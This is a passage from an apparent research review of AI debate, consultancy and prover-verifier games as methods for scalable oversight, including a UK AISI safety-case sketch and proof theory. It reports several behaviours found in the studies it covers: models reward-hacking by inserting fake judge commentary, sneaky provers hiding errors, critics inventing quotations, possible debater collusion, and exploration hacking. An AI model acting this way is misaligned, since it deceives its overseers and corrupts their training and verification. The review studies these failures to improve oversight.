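Carro and colleagues compared human and model judges on 100 pairs of opposing statements. The statements covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules). They also wrote one true and one false general belief about each development. For example, someone who thinks supersonic airliners never existed is more likely to accept a false statement about how the US government treated them in the 1970s. About half of the judges started with the false general belief.

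Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for assigned statements in three turns of up to 100 words. The 507 human participants each judged one exchange. The table gives their accuracy just before and just after the debate or consultancy, and leaves out the later discussions some of them had.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a question on a related subject | 50.6% | 58.4% |
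| Debate, before discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% |
| Debate, before discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% |

Only the 16-point rise in the second row is statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. That rise may exaggerate the benefit, because the group started well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages imply about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups this small, the final nine-point difference between them could easily be due to chance.

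The other groups strengthen the case for debate. Three of them answered the same question before and after a debate, and together they went from about 48% to 59%. This gain is smaller than the headline figure, but it comes from more than 300 people and is hard to explain by guessing. But the consultancy group is too small to show precisely how much better debate is.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether low confidence could serve as a reason to abstain. Across the debate and human-discussion groups, 61.3% of verdicts after the debate were right. Among verdicts given with at least 85% confidence, 75.0% were right, but these made up only 27.6% of the total. A "not proven" rule at that threshold would leave most questions open, and a quarter of the remaining verdicts would still be wrong.

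The results for model judges were mixed. Carro and colleagues tested each model as it was, and again with instructions to hold either the true or the false general belief.

| Judge | No assigned belief, before → after debate | Assigned belief, before → after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% | 51.5% → 52.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% |
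| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% | 52.3% → 50.8% |

Three of the ten changes are statistically significant, all of them improvements: GPT-5.2 without an assigned belief, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with one. Sonnet's drop is not quite significant. Without an assigned belief, accuracy fell for each of three small open-source models, most sharply for Gemma-3-4B, from 72.3% to 47.5%. A judge that already knows most of the answers has little to gain from a debate, and a very weak judge may be unable to tell which argument is better.

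The assigned beliefs are a poor substitute for human opinions. Each model had instructions to answer from a given perspective, but also to change its mind if the debate gave it good reason. As Carro and colleagues acknowledge, a model might treat these as conflicting. Sonnet's results look like a judge trying to stay in character. When its assigned belief was false, its accuracy fell from 13% to 8% after debate but rose from 11% to 21% after consultancy. A debate always provides an argument for the assigned belief, whereas a consultant may provide only arguments against it.

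Rahman and colleagues got better results from models imitating particular people. With debate, these judges were 78.5% accurate, compared with 70.1% for human judges and 69.8% for models without a persona. Carro and colleagues think the assigned beliefs may have overridden the models' prior knowledge more in one study than in the other. The gap shows how much the prompt can affect a simulated judge.

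### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions that predict whether debate will help. In debate, one model proposed a solution to a problem, and a second copy of that model, the critic, said whether it agreed and argued for its view. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. The paper compared debate with open consultancy, in which the proposer defended its solution without a critic. The judge could see the whole problem in both formats.

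The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from examples of coloured grids. Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall into one score for "correct" verdicts and another for "incorrect" verdicts, then averages the two scores. A judge that approves everything therefore scores low. They also reviewed transcripts to see whether judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the problem themselves.

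| Proposer and critic, then judge | Task | Gain from debate, in points | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

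Debate helped the first three pairs and made no clear difference to the others. With a simpler prompt for the judge, the gain for the first pair fell to 7.3 points, so its size depends partly on the prompt's wording. The gains came mostly from judges rejecting wrong solutions. The critic might supply an input on which the code failed, much as `[2, 1, 2]` refutes the claim about the sorting code, or show that a proposed rule did not fit one of the grids.

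Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate works only if the critic is better at recognising wrong solutions than the judge is alone, and the judge checks what the critic says instead of merely summarising it. In the two pairs where debate failed, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked less often once it could read a critic's opinion. Because the two conditions failed together, five pairs cannot show whether each is necessary. Elasky and colleagues also note another possible explanation, which is that the harder task and the stronger models tended to go together.

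In the successful pairs, the judge's score after debate was within three points of the critic's own score, so a user might have done almost as well by asking the critic directly. This works if the critic is honest, and the experiment gave it no reason to be dishonest, since it was free to agree or disagree. Irving and colleagues wanted a method that would work even when the user could not trust either debater. The experiment shows that a weaker judge can benefit from a second opinion, but it does not show that the judge can withstand a critic that is trying to mislead it.

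Another drawback of using a copy of the proposer as the critic is that when the critic erred, it usually approved a wrong solution rather than inventing an objection. One would expect this if both copies tend to make the same mistakes, as in the consistent errors that Tan and colleagues studied.

Judges who saw only the opening statements gave the same verdict as those who also saw rebuttals in 94 to 99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues had likewise found that the number of turns made little difference. For tasks like these, a single independent critique seems to provide nearly all the benefit with less computation. On the programming tasks, adding a second consultant instead of a critic did not close the gap, so extra computation alone did not explain the benefit.

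Other work also suggests that the judge's ability matters. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) ran debates on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. More capable judges did better, while the debaters' capability had little effect on who won. Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found that stronger debaters led to modestly more accurate verdicts. Engels and colleagues also note that they assumed the debaters would compete in earnest, and that advanced debaters might work together to deceive the judge.

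A judge who can check a few facts may do worse than one who can check none. A forum post, *limited verification can hurt debate oversight*, describes debates in which model judges could ask a fixed number of questions to verify facts. With no questions, a 70-billion-parameter judge let the dishonest debater win 1.9% of the time. The rate rose to 9.4% with two questions and was 5.3% with five. It reached zero with twenty, though in only 39 debates. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the rate rose from 18.6% with no questions to 26.1% with two. This may be because judges who confirm a true but unimportant statement give the debater too much credit for it. If so, telling judges to verify more could backfire unless they also know which statements to verify.

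### Systematic error and juries

An average accuracy of 60 or 70% does not show how a judge will fare against a debater that has learned the judge's weaknesses. A debater cannot predict random mistakes, which makes them hard to exploit, but if a judge reliably falls for a certain kind of argument, the debater can use it every time. Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call for solutions to this problem in *Judge Hacking in Recursive Debate Protocols*. According to Carro and colleagues, the paper shows that systematic judging errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries might reduce the risk.

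How much a jury helps depends on how accurate its members are and whether they make the same mistakes. If each member is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote of three members is right 65% of the time, and a majority vote of seven is right 71% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, these figures fall to 35% and 29%. If all the members make the same mistakes because they share a bias, adding more of them does not change the jury's accuracy.

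Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury, including group votes that combined the answers of human judges from the debate and discussion groups. The votes were right 43.1% of the time before debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%. The researchers describe voting as producing the largest gains, but this is partly because the votes started so low. Individual judges in the same groups reached 61.3% after debate, so voting added only one to four points to the final accuracy. Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

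The researchers assigned the true belief to some members of each model panel and the false belief to the others. Increasing panel size from three to seven members did not significantly improve the result in any format. Discussion often led members to adopt the majority view, whether or not it was right. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true belief gave up a right answer in 25.8% of cases, while a lone judge with the false belief switched to the right answer in 17.7%. Requiring a consensus lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

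Mixed panels did better. In panels of seven with different models and personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%, and members were more likely to abandon a false belief than a true one. This supports the argument for diversity, but the experiment cannot separate the effect of different models from that of different personas. It also did not test voting in mixed panels, which would be the simplest form of diverse jury.

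Carro and colleagues suggest that the success of wrong views in uniform panels could challenge the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But the panels are only loosely comparable to debate, because their members were not competing for a judge's verdict and faced pressure to agree with the majority, which is absent from a debate between two sides. The experiments also do not test the danger Voudouris and colleagues describe, because the debaters argued for fixed statements. A debater trying to exploit a jury would look for the statements its members were most likely to get wrong.

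### What consultancy shows about dialogue games

Consultancy broadly resembles a dialogue game, since one party makes a claim and the judge challenges it. In the COVID-19 study, judges sided with a wrong consultant in 63% of sessions, even though they could ask it questions. Poor results like this could be read as evidence against dialogue games in general.

Consultancy lacks two of the rules that make a challenger's questions effective. Nobody keeps a record of the consultant's commitments, so it can drop an awkward statement or change what it meant, and the judge has to notice. There is also no rule that the claimant loses by default if it fails to prove its case. The judge can only choose between two answers, so rejecting the consultant's answer means accepting the other one, for which nobody has argued.

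It is unclear how much these rules would help. A commitment store exposes contradictions, but Khan and colleagues found that judges mainly failed because they never obtained the key evidence. If a judge asked a dishonest consultant whether anything in the story counts against its answer, the consultant could say no. The denial would be recorded, but a judge who cannot read the story could not show that it was false. A recorded answer about the sorting code is more useful because the judge can run the line and compare the result with the answer.

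A default against the claimant might make more difference. When Sedoc and colleagues told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, Haiku, which could reject an answer without endorsing another, accepted only 6 to 9% of them. This is far below 63%, but the judges, questions and models were all different, so the default may explain little of the gap. To find out, researchers would need to test the same consultant, questions and judge under two conditions, and let the judge answer "not proven" in only one.

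Neither rule gives the judge good questions to ask. Elasky and colleagues left out judge questions because early tests found that they had no significant effect on accuracy, which agreed with Khan and colleagues' results. In the pairs where debate helped, all of the gain came from a critic's opening statement.

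## Training models on the verdicts of debates and verifiers

The AI debaters and consultants in those experiments did not learn from the verdicts, so if a judge fell for a bad argument, the only result was one wrong answer. When the verdict becomes a training reward, the model learns to produce whatever wins, so bad arguments that persuade the judge become more common. A training protocol therefore has to make sound reasons win more often than unsound ones, even as the model learns how the judge decides.

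Developers already train language models on the verdicts of other models, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A judge model scores each answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual failure is reward hacking, in which scores keep rising because the model has found answers the judge overrates. Testing the judge beforehand is a poor safeguard against this. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared judges that reason before scoring with judges that do not. After fine-tuning, the two kinds were much closer in how well they agreed with a stronger judge on a fixed set of answers, but this agreement did not accurately reflect how well they worked in training.

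When developers know the correct answers, as in much of mathematics, they can reward the model for being right without using a judge. This is called training on verifiable rewards. Debate and prover–verifier games change the reward in different ways.

| Method | What earns a reward | Does the judge learn too? | Needs known answers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiable rewards | A final answer that matches the known one | There is no judge | Yes |
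| AI feedback | The judge's approval | No | No |
| Debate | The judge's verdict for one side over the other | No | No |
| Prover–verifier game | In the helpful role, a correct solution that the verifier rates highly; in the sneaky role, a wrong one | Yes, every round | Yes |

### Debaters trained on a judge's confidence

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate copies of itself. They say that earlier work on training debaters, which Anthropic described in a 2023 progress update, did not significantly improve judges' accuracy.

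The questions came from QuALITY, and the judge could not read the stories they were about. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. Each gave two speeches, writing at the same time as its opponent. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that Arnesen and colleagues had fine-tuned on human verdicts from earlier experiments. Without the fine-tuning, GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with a lone consultant 72% of the time.

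Training repeated the following steps:

1. The model writes two alternative speeches for the same side of the same debate.
2. The debate continues from each speech to its end. The judge's final confidence in that side becomes the speech's reward, r₀ or r₁.
3. A formula turns the two rewards into a target probability that the first speech is better: σ(γr₀ − γr₁), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and γ is a fixed scale. If γ were 5, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 would give a target of 73%.
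4. Training shifts the model's preference between the speeches towards that target, with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model.

A speech that does slightly better than its alternative therefore gets a small push, and one that does much better gets a large push.

Judges were right 4 percentage points more often after Arnesen and colleagues trained the debaters. They also trained consultants to persuade the same judge without an opponent, and found no such improvement in the judge's accuracy as the consultants became more persuasive.

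The gain in accuracy is some evidence that training produced better arguments. The same model argued both sides of every debate, so a general increase in persuasiveness should have helped both sides about equally. Since accuracy rose, training must have helped the right side more. However, the improvement may lie in the choice of quotations, because the judge depended on the debaters for every fact about the story.

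Rebuttal seems to have contributed little. When the judge read speeches from two consultants who had never seen each other's arguments, accuracy was nearly as high as in debate. Most of debate's lead over a single consultant therefore came from hearing both sides.

The experiment also does not show whether debate training would achieve its main purpose, which is to lead a model to choose true answers. The researchers assigned each debater an answer to defend, so the debaters never chose one themselves.

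### Training the verifier as well

In 2021, Anil and others proposed prover–verifier games, in which the verifier learns along with the provers. They proved that some versions of the game have better equilibria than others, and tested the idea on toy problems, according to *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024).

Kirchner and colleagues, then at OpenAI, applied the game to grade-school mathematics, using models from the GPT-4 family. They wanted *legible* solutions, in which a reader could spot any errors. Like the defended reasons sought in dialogue games, a legible solution lets someone check the answer without knowing how the model found it.

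One model plays both provers, and its instructions tell it which role to take. A round has three steps:

1. The researchers collect solutions from provers of earlier rounds and label each as right or wrong by its final answer. A smaller model, the verifier, learns from these to score right solutions above wrong ones.
2. The prover trains against this verifier. In the helpful role it earns most for solutions that are correct and convincing, and in the sneaky role for solutions that are wrong and convincing.
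3. The new solutions join the collection, and the next round begins with a verifier that trains on the latest tricks.

In the theoretical version of the game, a prover always gets a higher reward for a solution that fits its role than for one that does not, however convincing the latter is. The helpful prover therefore cannot gain by giving a persuasive wrong answer.

With the sorting code, the first verifier might give `sorted(set(xs))` a high score because the explanation sounds right. The sneaky prover would learn to submit it. In the next round, the verifier's training data would include this code, labeled "wrong", and the code's score should fall. The helpful prover would then do better with solutions the verifier could easily tell apart from the sneaky ones. This whole process depends on somebody already knowing that the code is wrong.

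The verifier is both challenger and judge here, although it asks no questions. Kirchner and colleagues analyze an ideal version of the game in which the verifier moves first and the provers can produce any solution. They prove that the players are in equilibrium exactly when the helpful prover always gives correct solutions that the verifier fully accepts, and the verifier rejects every wrong solution. Because the verifier moves first, the sneaky prover can submit whichever wrong solution would score highest. A verifier that makes no mistakes against this opponent must therefore give every wrong solution a score of zero.

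Real models do not meet these conditions, because they can produce only some of the possible solutions and their training may not reach an equilibrium. The experiments therefore tested only whether the verifier became harder to fool with limited effort.

The verifier became harder to fool, and the benefits partly carried over to people. Over successive rounds, human checkers working under a time limit became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions. Training only for correct answers gave the highest accuracy but produced solutions that people found hard to check. Kirchner and colleagues call the accuracy lost by training for checkable solutions a *legibility tax*.

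But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, whose errors grew more subtle. Unlike the verifier, the people had not trained on such solutions. The training therefore helps a person reading the model's output only if the model is in its helpful role, and it also made the model better at hiding mistakes in its sneaky role.

*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) tries to avoid the loss of accuracy by using a separate model to solve the problems. The helpful prover's accuracy began to fall after some training in a reproduction of the original game, as it had for Kirchner and colleagues, but not in the new version. The researchers stopped in the reproduction's fourth round because the sneaky prover had failed to match the helpful prover's scores for eight passes through the data. The verifier may have become robust by then, or the sneaky prover's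 training may have stalled.

### Debate as a defence against reward hacking

The tasks that most need a judge are ones without known answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind used known answers only to measure the results. Kenton also led the 2024 comparison of debate and consultancy on nine sets of questions. Carro and colleagues describe the 2026 paper as the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with training on AI feedback.

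The model was of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the competition-style mathematics problems. The model began slightly below this level and soon passed it. One step of debate training went as follows:

1. The model, as claimant, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The same model, as critic, reads the solution and writes a short critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
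3. The judge reads the problem, the solution and the critique, and decides whether the final answer is correct. It does this eight times independently.
4. If a share *r* of the votes favours the claimant, the claimant earns *r* and the critic earns 1 − *r*. With six votes out of eight, they earn 0.75 and 0.25. A critic that exceeds the word limit loses some of its reward.
5. To find out what works, the training program picks one of the two turns at random and generates several alternatives for it, keeping any earlier turn fixed. Training makes the alternatives that earn more more likely.

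Suppose two of the alternatives are `sorted(set(xs))` and `sorted(xs)`. A judge that reads them without a critique might give each seven votes, so training on those votes would not favor the correct code. If a critic points out that the first drops a duplicate from `[2, 1, 2]`, the first might get one vote and the second six.

This design has no default verdict. If the votes split evenly, each side gets half the reward. In preliminary experiments, Kenton and colleagues also let the judge declare a draw, and debate then did no better than AI feedback alone. This may be because a critic gains less from finding the flaw if it can settle for a draw.

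| Training | Highest accuracy on new problems | Later in training |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback | 72.6% | Accuracy falls while the reward rises |
| Debate | 74.7% | Accuracy stays near its peak |
| Verifiable rewards | 77.3% | Accuracy levels off |

Debate scored 74.74, compared with 72.63 for AI feedback and 77.30 for verifiable rewards, so it closed about 45% of the gap between them. Its lead over AI feedback is only about two points, based on four debate runs and three runs without a critic. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at one problem as independent.

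The second result matters more because a developer without known answers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so a method that declines after its peak is dangerous even if the peak is high. Under AI feedback, the judge's verdicts also matched the truth less and less as training went on. The model began to add commentary to its solutions, written as if it came from the judge or the critic. About 90% of solutions included this fake commentary by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the model did not start adding fake commentary, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

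Slower learning may explain some of the delay. For stability, debate training used a quarter of the learning rate, and only half of each batch of examples trained the solutions. A model that changes more slowly will take longer to find a judge's weaknesses.

Kenton and colleagues then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than fifty words. With this judge, AI feedback led to hacking sooner. Adding a critique helped, and letting the claimant rebut it brought accuracy almost back to what debate achieved with the stronger judge. Rebuttals had added nothing with the stronger judge, and they had hardly affected the verdicts in Elasky and colleagues' untrained debates. They may matter mainly when the judge cannot work through the problem alone.

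The critic also needs limits. Without a word limit, its critiques grew long, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will lead to this kind of judge hacking unless designers limit the players. Word limits prevented it, but they may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

Instructions to be honest made no lasting difference. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did, but by the end it rarely did because confirming them earned little reward. Training also overrode an instruction telling the claimant to give wrong answers, and accuracy reached nearly the same peak as before. This is a mild test, because a model that has learned to deceive may be harder to correct than one that has just received a bad instruction.

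Kenton and colleagues compare their results with those of Wells and others (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Wells and others used an easier set of problems, most of which their model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, could already solve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and others limited how long the model could reason. Accuracy rose during training, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge, whose verdicts became less reliable.

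These two findings are compatible because training compares different solutions to the same problem. Suppose a misled judge accepts only 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones. It still rewards correct solutions four times as often as wrong ones, so the model can keep improving. But a user who relied on the same judge to decide which answers to trust would reject most of the correct ones.

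### Better reasons or better persuasion

More correct answers do not necessarily come with better reasons. The judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment ruled on the final answer, and the researchers measured only whether that answer was right, so the peak of 74.7% under debate training is the share of correct final answers. The share of solutions with valid reasoning may be lower. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found that, on problems from many mathematics competitions, solutions with correct answers often contain flawed reasoning. Kenton and colleagues report that the trained model still took shortcuts.

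The rule also makes the judge's work harder, because an answer may be right even when a step in the solution is wrong. After finding a bad step, the judge may still have to solve the problem itself to rule on the answer, which debate was supposed to make unnecessary. A judge that ruled on the reasoning could stop at the first serious error, but researchers would then need another way to measure success, since they can't use a list of correct answers to tell which arguments are valid.

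The critiques were often poor. Some pointed out steps the solution had skipped, while others quibbled about wording, such as whether the numbers in a problem were real or complex. With the weakened judge, the critic mostly bluffed, inventing quotations or claiming that the claimant had misread the question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, defend the design by saying that developers would keep only the claimant's first solution and discard the rest of the debate, so on their view a critic may lie as long as the solutions improve. They compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who argues the client's case regardless of guilt.

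That is a reasonable aim for training, but it doesn't give the user a defended reason. The user receives an unchallenged solution from a model that has learned to write solutions that survive challenges. The value of such a solution depends on how good the challenges were in training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton list the critic's behaviour as perhaps the most pressing limitation of their work.

A further experiment suggests why good critiques are hard to learn. Kenton and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong fairly well when rewarded for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its verdicts too erratic to learn from.

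Persuasion may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues trained models on only a fifth of the problems, the model trained on known answers did much worse on new problems than on those it had trained on. The gap was smaller for the model trained on the judge's verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge tends to make the same mistakes on every question, whereas mathematical skills are more specific to each problem. If so, training on a few questions where the judge is easy to fool could affect the model's behaviour on many others.

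Kirchner and colleagues offer the most direct evidence about reasons, because they tested whether people could tell right solutions from wrong ones. Their helpful prover's solutions became easier to judge, but the problems were simple and the training depended on known answers throughout. Nobody has shown the same effect for debate training. Showing it would require giving people solutions from before and after training and asking them to find the errors.

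### What a safety case would have to show

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2025, Buhl and others at the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sketched one, based on debate training, for an AI system that does research inside an AI company. The system works in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The sketch defines honesty as giving correct answers, so a right answer with bad reasoning counts as honest.

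The argument needs four claims, where ε is the highest acceptable error rate.

| Claim | Proposed support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Training has brought both debaters close to their best play | Rewards have stopped rising, and a proof shows that good players need only realistic amounts of computation | A way to show that the debaters have not avoided better strategies |
| When both play near their best, the system errs in at most a share ε of cases | A proof that debate matches a far longer process of argument, and evidence that this process finds the truth | A remedy for obfuscated arguments, reliable human judgments, and evidence that small errors do not change the result |
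| The error rate stays below ε in use | Training continues during use | A substitute for settings where even a few errors could do great harm |
| Errors at this rate cannot cause an unacceptable outcome | Isolation, resets and repeated debates about each paper | A sound estimate of how many bad actions serious harm would take |

The first claim faces a problem called exploration hacking. Training can reinforce only what a model tries, so if a debater never uses a strong counterargument, perhaps to keep it from human judges, training cannot reinforce that argument. Rewards would then level off as if both debaters were playing their best. UK AISI lists several ideas for detecting this, such as training one debater further while the other stays fixed, but says nobody yet knows how to obtain a robust guarantee.

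Kenton and colleagues matched claimants and critics from slightly different stages of training against each other. For about the first 40% of training, later claimants tended to beat earlier ones. After that, neither claimants nor critics improved consistently. This suggests that training had settled, but it does not rule out a better strategy that neither side had tried.

The second claim compares a debate with an imaginary process that considers every argument and counterargument and has a human judge each line of reasoning, whereas a real debate follows only one. UK AISI compares this to a single game of Go, which is evidence of who plays better even though the players make only a few of the possible moves. The comparison fails if a debater can win with an obfuscated argument. The sketch relies on a newer protocol, prover–estimator debate, to prevent this. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan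 and Hou report problems from the first attempt to train language models on this protocol, even though the rewards were carefully matched to the theory.

Even the full process could give wrong results. Some truths come from long experience and may be hard to establish by a chain of explicit arguments. A debater might also use one term in different senses in different parts of an argument, as with the iceberg, and a judge who saw only one part would not notice. Of the human judges' errors, UK AISI worries only about the systematic ones, because it expects random errors to cancel out during training.

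The third and fourth claims are easier to support because the sketch restricts how the company uses the system. Suppose a research project involves 1,000 actions, ε is 1%, and sabotaging the project would take 50 bad actions. The system would average ten errors per project. If the errors were independent, 50 in one project would be practically impossible. But a system that made 50 errors in one project out of five and none in the others would have the same average. The fourth claim therefore needs evidence about how errors cluster, as well as a low error rate. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for a system to coordinate across projects, but does not stop it from concentrating its errors in one of them.

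UK AISI says that the overall argument is not strong with current techniques. Later experiments support the narrower conclusion that a critic can slow or prevent one kind of failure in training on mathematics problems. They are far from establishing a bound on errors. At its best, the debate-trained model still got about a quarter of the new problems wrong.

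## Formal proofs with and without an opposing debater

UK AISI's safety case relies on a proof that debate gives the same answers as a far longer process of argument. Theorists have proved results of this kind for idealised debaters since 2018, and in 2026 others proved similar results for a single claimant without an opponent. Comparing the two sets of results shows what a second debater adds and under what conditions it helps.

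### Interactive proofs and PSPACE

In a classic interactive proof, the claimant has unlimited computing power and may lie. The judge must finish in polynomial time, meaning its work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or cube.

Some claims can be proved in one message. For example, a claimant that says a conflict-free timetable exists can produce one for the judge to check. Showing that White can force a win in a board game is harder, because White needs a good answer to every possible reply, and the full list of replies would be far too long to read. In a debate, the claimant and the challenger play the game instead, with the claimant as White and the challenger as Black, and the judge only has to see who won. If White can force a win, a perfect claimant wins whatever the challenger does, and if White can't, a perfect challenger wins. The claim about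 the sorting code leads to a very short game of this kind, in which the challenger picks a list and the judge runs the code on it.

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. It includes working out which player can force a win in many board games that end after a limited number of moves. Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debates with polynomially many turns can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE.

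A debate can check a very long computation by repeatedly halving it. Suppose the claimant says that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes". The claimant then states what the computer's memory contains halfway through. If the final answer is wrong, at least one half contains a mistake, and the challenger picks that half. After 20 such rounds only one step is left, and the judge checks it. Checking a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps would take only 100 rounds.

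Adi Shamir had already shown in a 1992 paper that a single claimant can also convince a judge of the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a result known as IP = PSPACE. So for problems with a complete mathematical description, adding an opponent does not let a judge verify more answers.

Both results are about what is possible in principle, because the claimant may need exponentially many steps. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) doubt that any physical AI will solve the hardest problems in PSPACE. They expect AI systems to surpass people mainly by learning facts that people have not learned.

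### Computations that consult a person

The single-claimant method requires access to the computation's individual steps, which it turns into equations between polynomials. The judge tests these equations at random points. Two different polynomials of low degree agree at only a few points, so a false equation will probably fail the test. Freivalds's test for matrix products works on a similar principle.

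Nobody can write human judgment as a formula, so theorists model it as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it reaches its answers. Each request for an answer is an oracle query. If a task depends on whether a contract clause is clear, the judge can ask a lawyer, but there is no formula for the lawyer's answers, and the lawyer couldn't answer a question about a random point between two clauses.

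A result *relativizes* if it still holds when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. The 2018 debate result relativizes because the debaters can still halve the computation repeatedly, and if the last remaining step is a question for the oracle, the judge asks it. IP = PSPACE does not relativize. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the theorem can be false when the parties have access to an oracle, so no proof could extend it to every oracle.

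An extreme example shows why. Suppose a task consists of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and a document is approved if the number of "yes" answers is even. One false answer reverses the result. If a claimant with no opponent lies about one answer, a judge who checks 500 answers at random has a 50% chance of catching the lie, and must check 950 to have a 95% chance. An opponent who knows the answers can point out the false one, so the judge needs to check only that answer.

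*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) cites the UK AISI alignment team's view that an interactive proof has to relativize to be relevant to AI safety. Relativization matters because most proposals for supervising AI involve human judgment at some point.

### One side writes out the work and the other names a step

In the 2018 result, an honest debater might need exponentially many steps to defend the truth. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras wanted a debate that an honest system could win with about as much work as doing the task once. They call it *doubly-efficient* because the honest debater's work is manageable and the judge's is far smaller. Everyone starts with the same instructions for the task. The simplest version then has three steps:

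1. The claimant carries out the instructions and writes down every step, including the answer it expects a person to give to each question of judgment.
2. The challenger goes through the same work and names one step that it says is wrong, along with the earlier entries that this step depends on.
3. The judge reads only that step and those entries. If the step involves human judgment, the judge puts the question to a person. The claimant wins if the step is correct, and the challenger wins if it is not.

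If the final answer is wrong, at least one step must fail to follow from the entries before it. An honest challenger can find such a step by doing the work itself. If the claimant has done everything correctly, every step follows, and the challenger loses whichever step it names. The honest side therefore always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge makes at most one oracle query, however long the task is.

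This debate already has a claimant and a challenger. The challenger, the second debater, only has to persuade the judge about one step and does not have to defend an answer of its own. It has the same role as the challenger in the sorting dialogue, except that it must be able to do the whole task. The burden of proof is on the challenger, since the answer stands unless the challenger finds a wrong step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also propose running the debate without a human judge once training is over. The user would then trust the claimant's output as long as the challenger raised no objection.

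The claimant can also propose the method. If asked whether caffeine helps students learn, it could write a research plan and justify each part. The debate would then cover both the justifications and how the plan was carried out.

### When people disagree

The simple version assumes that a question of judgment always gets the same answer. People disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the protocol to cover answers that vary.

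Suppose the claimant is reviewing studies of caffeine and leaves one out because of a flaw in its method. It must state the probability that a person would agree about the flaw, say 3/4. The debaters then draw an answer at random with that probability and use it for the rest of the debate. Each contributes a random number without seeing the other's, so neither can control the result. The challenger can stop the debate at any step to dispute the stated probability. The judge then puts the question to many people, and the claimant wins if the share who agree is close enough to 3/4.

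Small errors in the probabilities could add up over a long task, so the theorem requires a limit on how sensitive the final result is to them. If each answer's probability changes by at most some amount, the probability of the final result must change by at most *K* times that amount. The number of human judgments then grows with *K*², but not with the length of the task.

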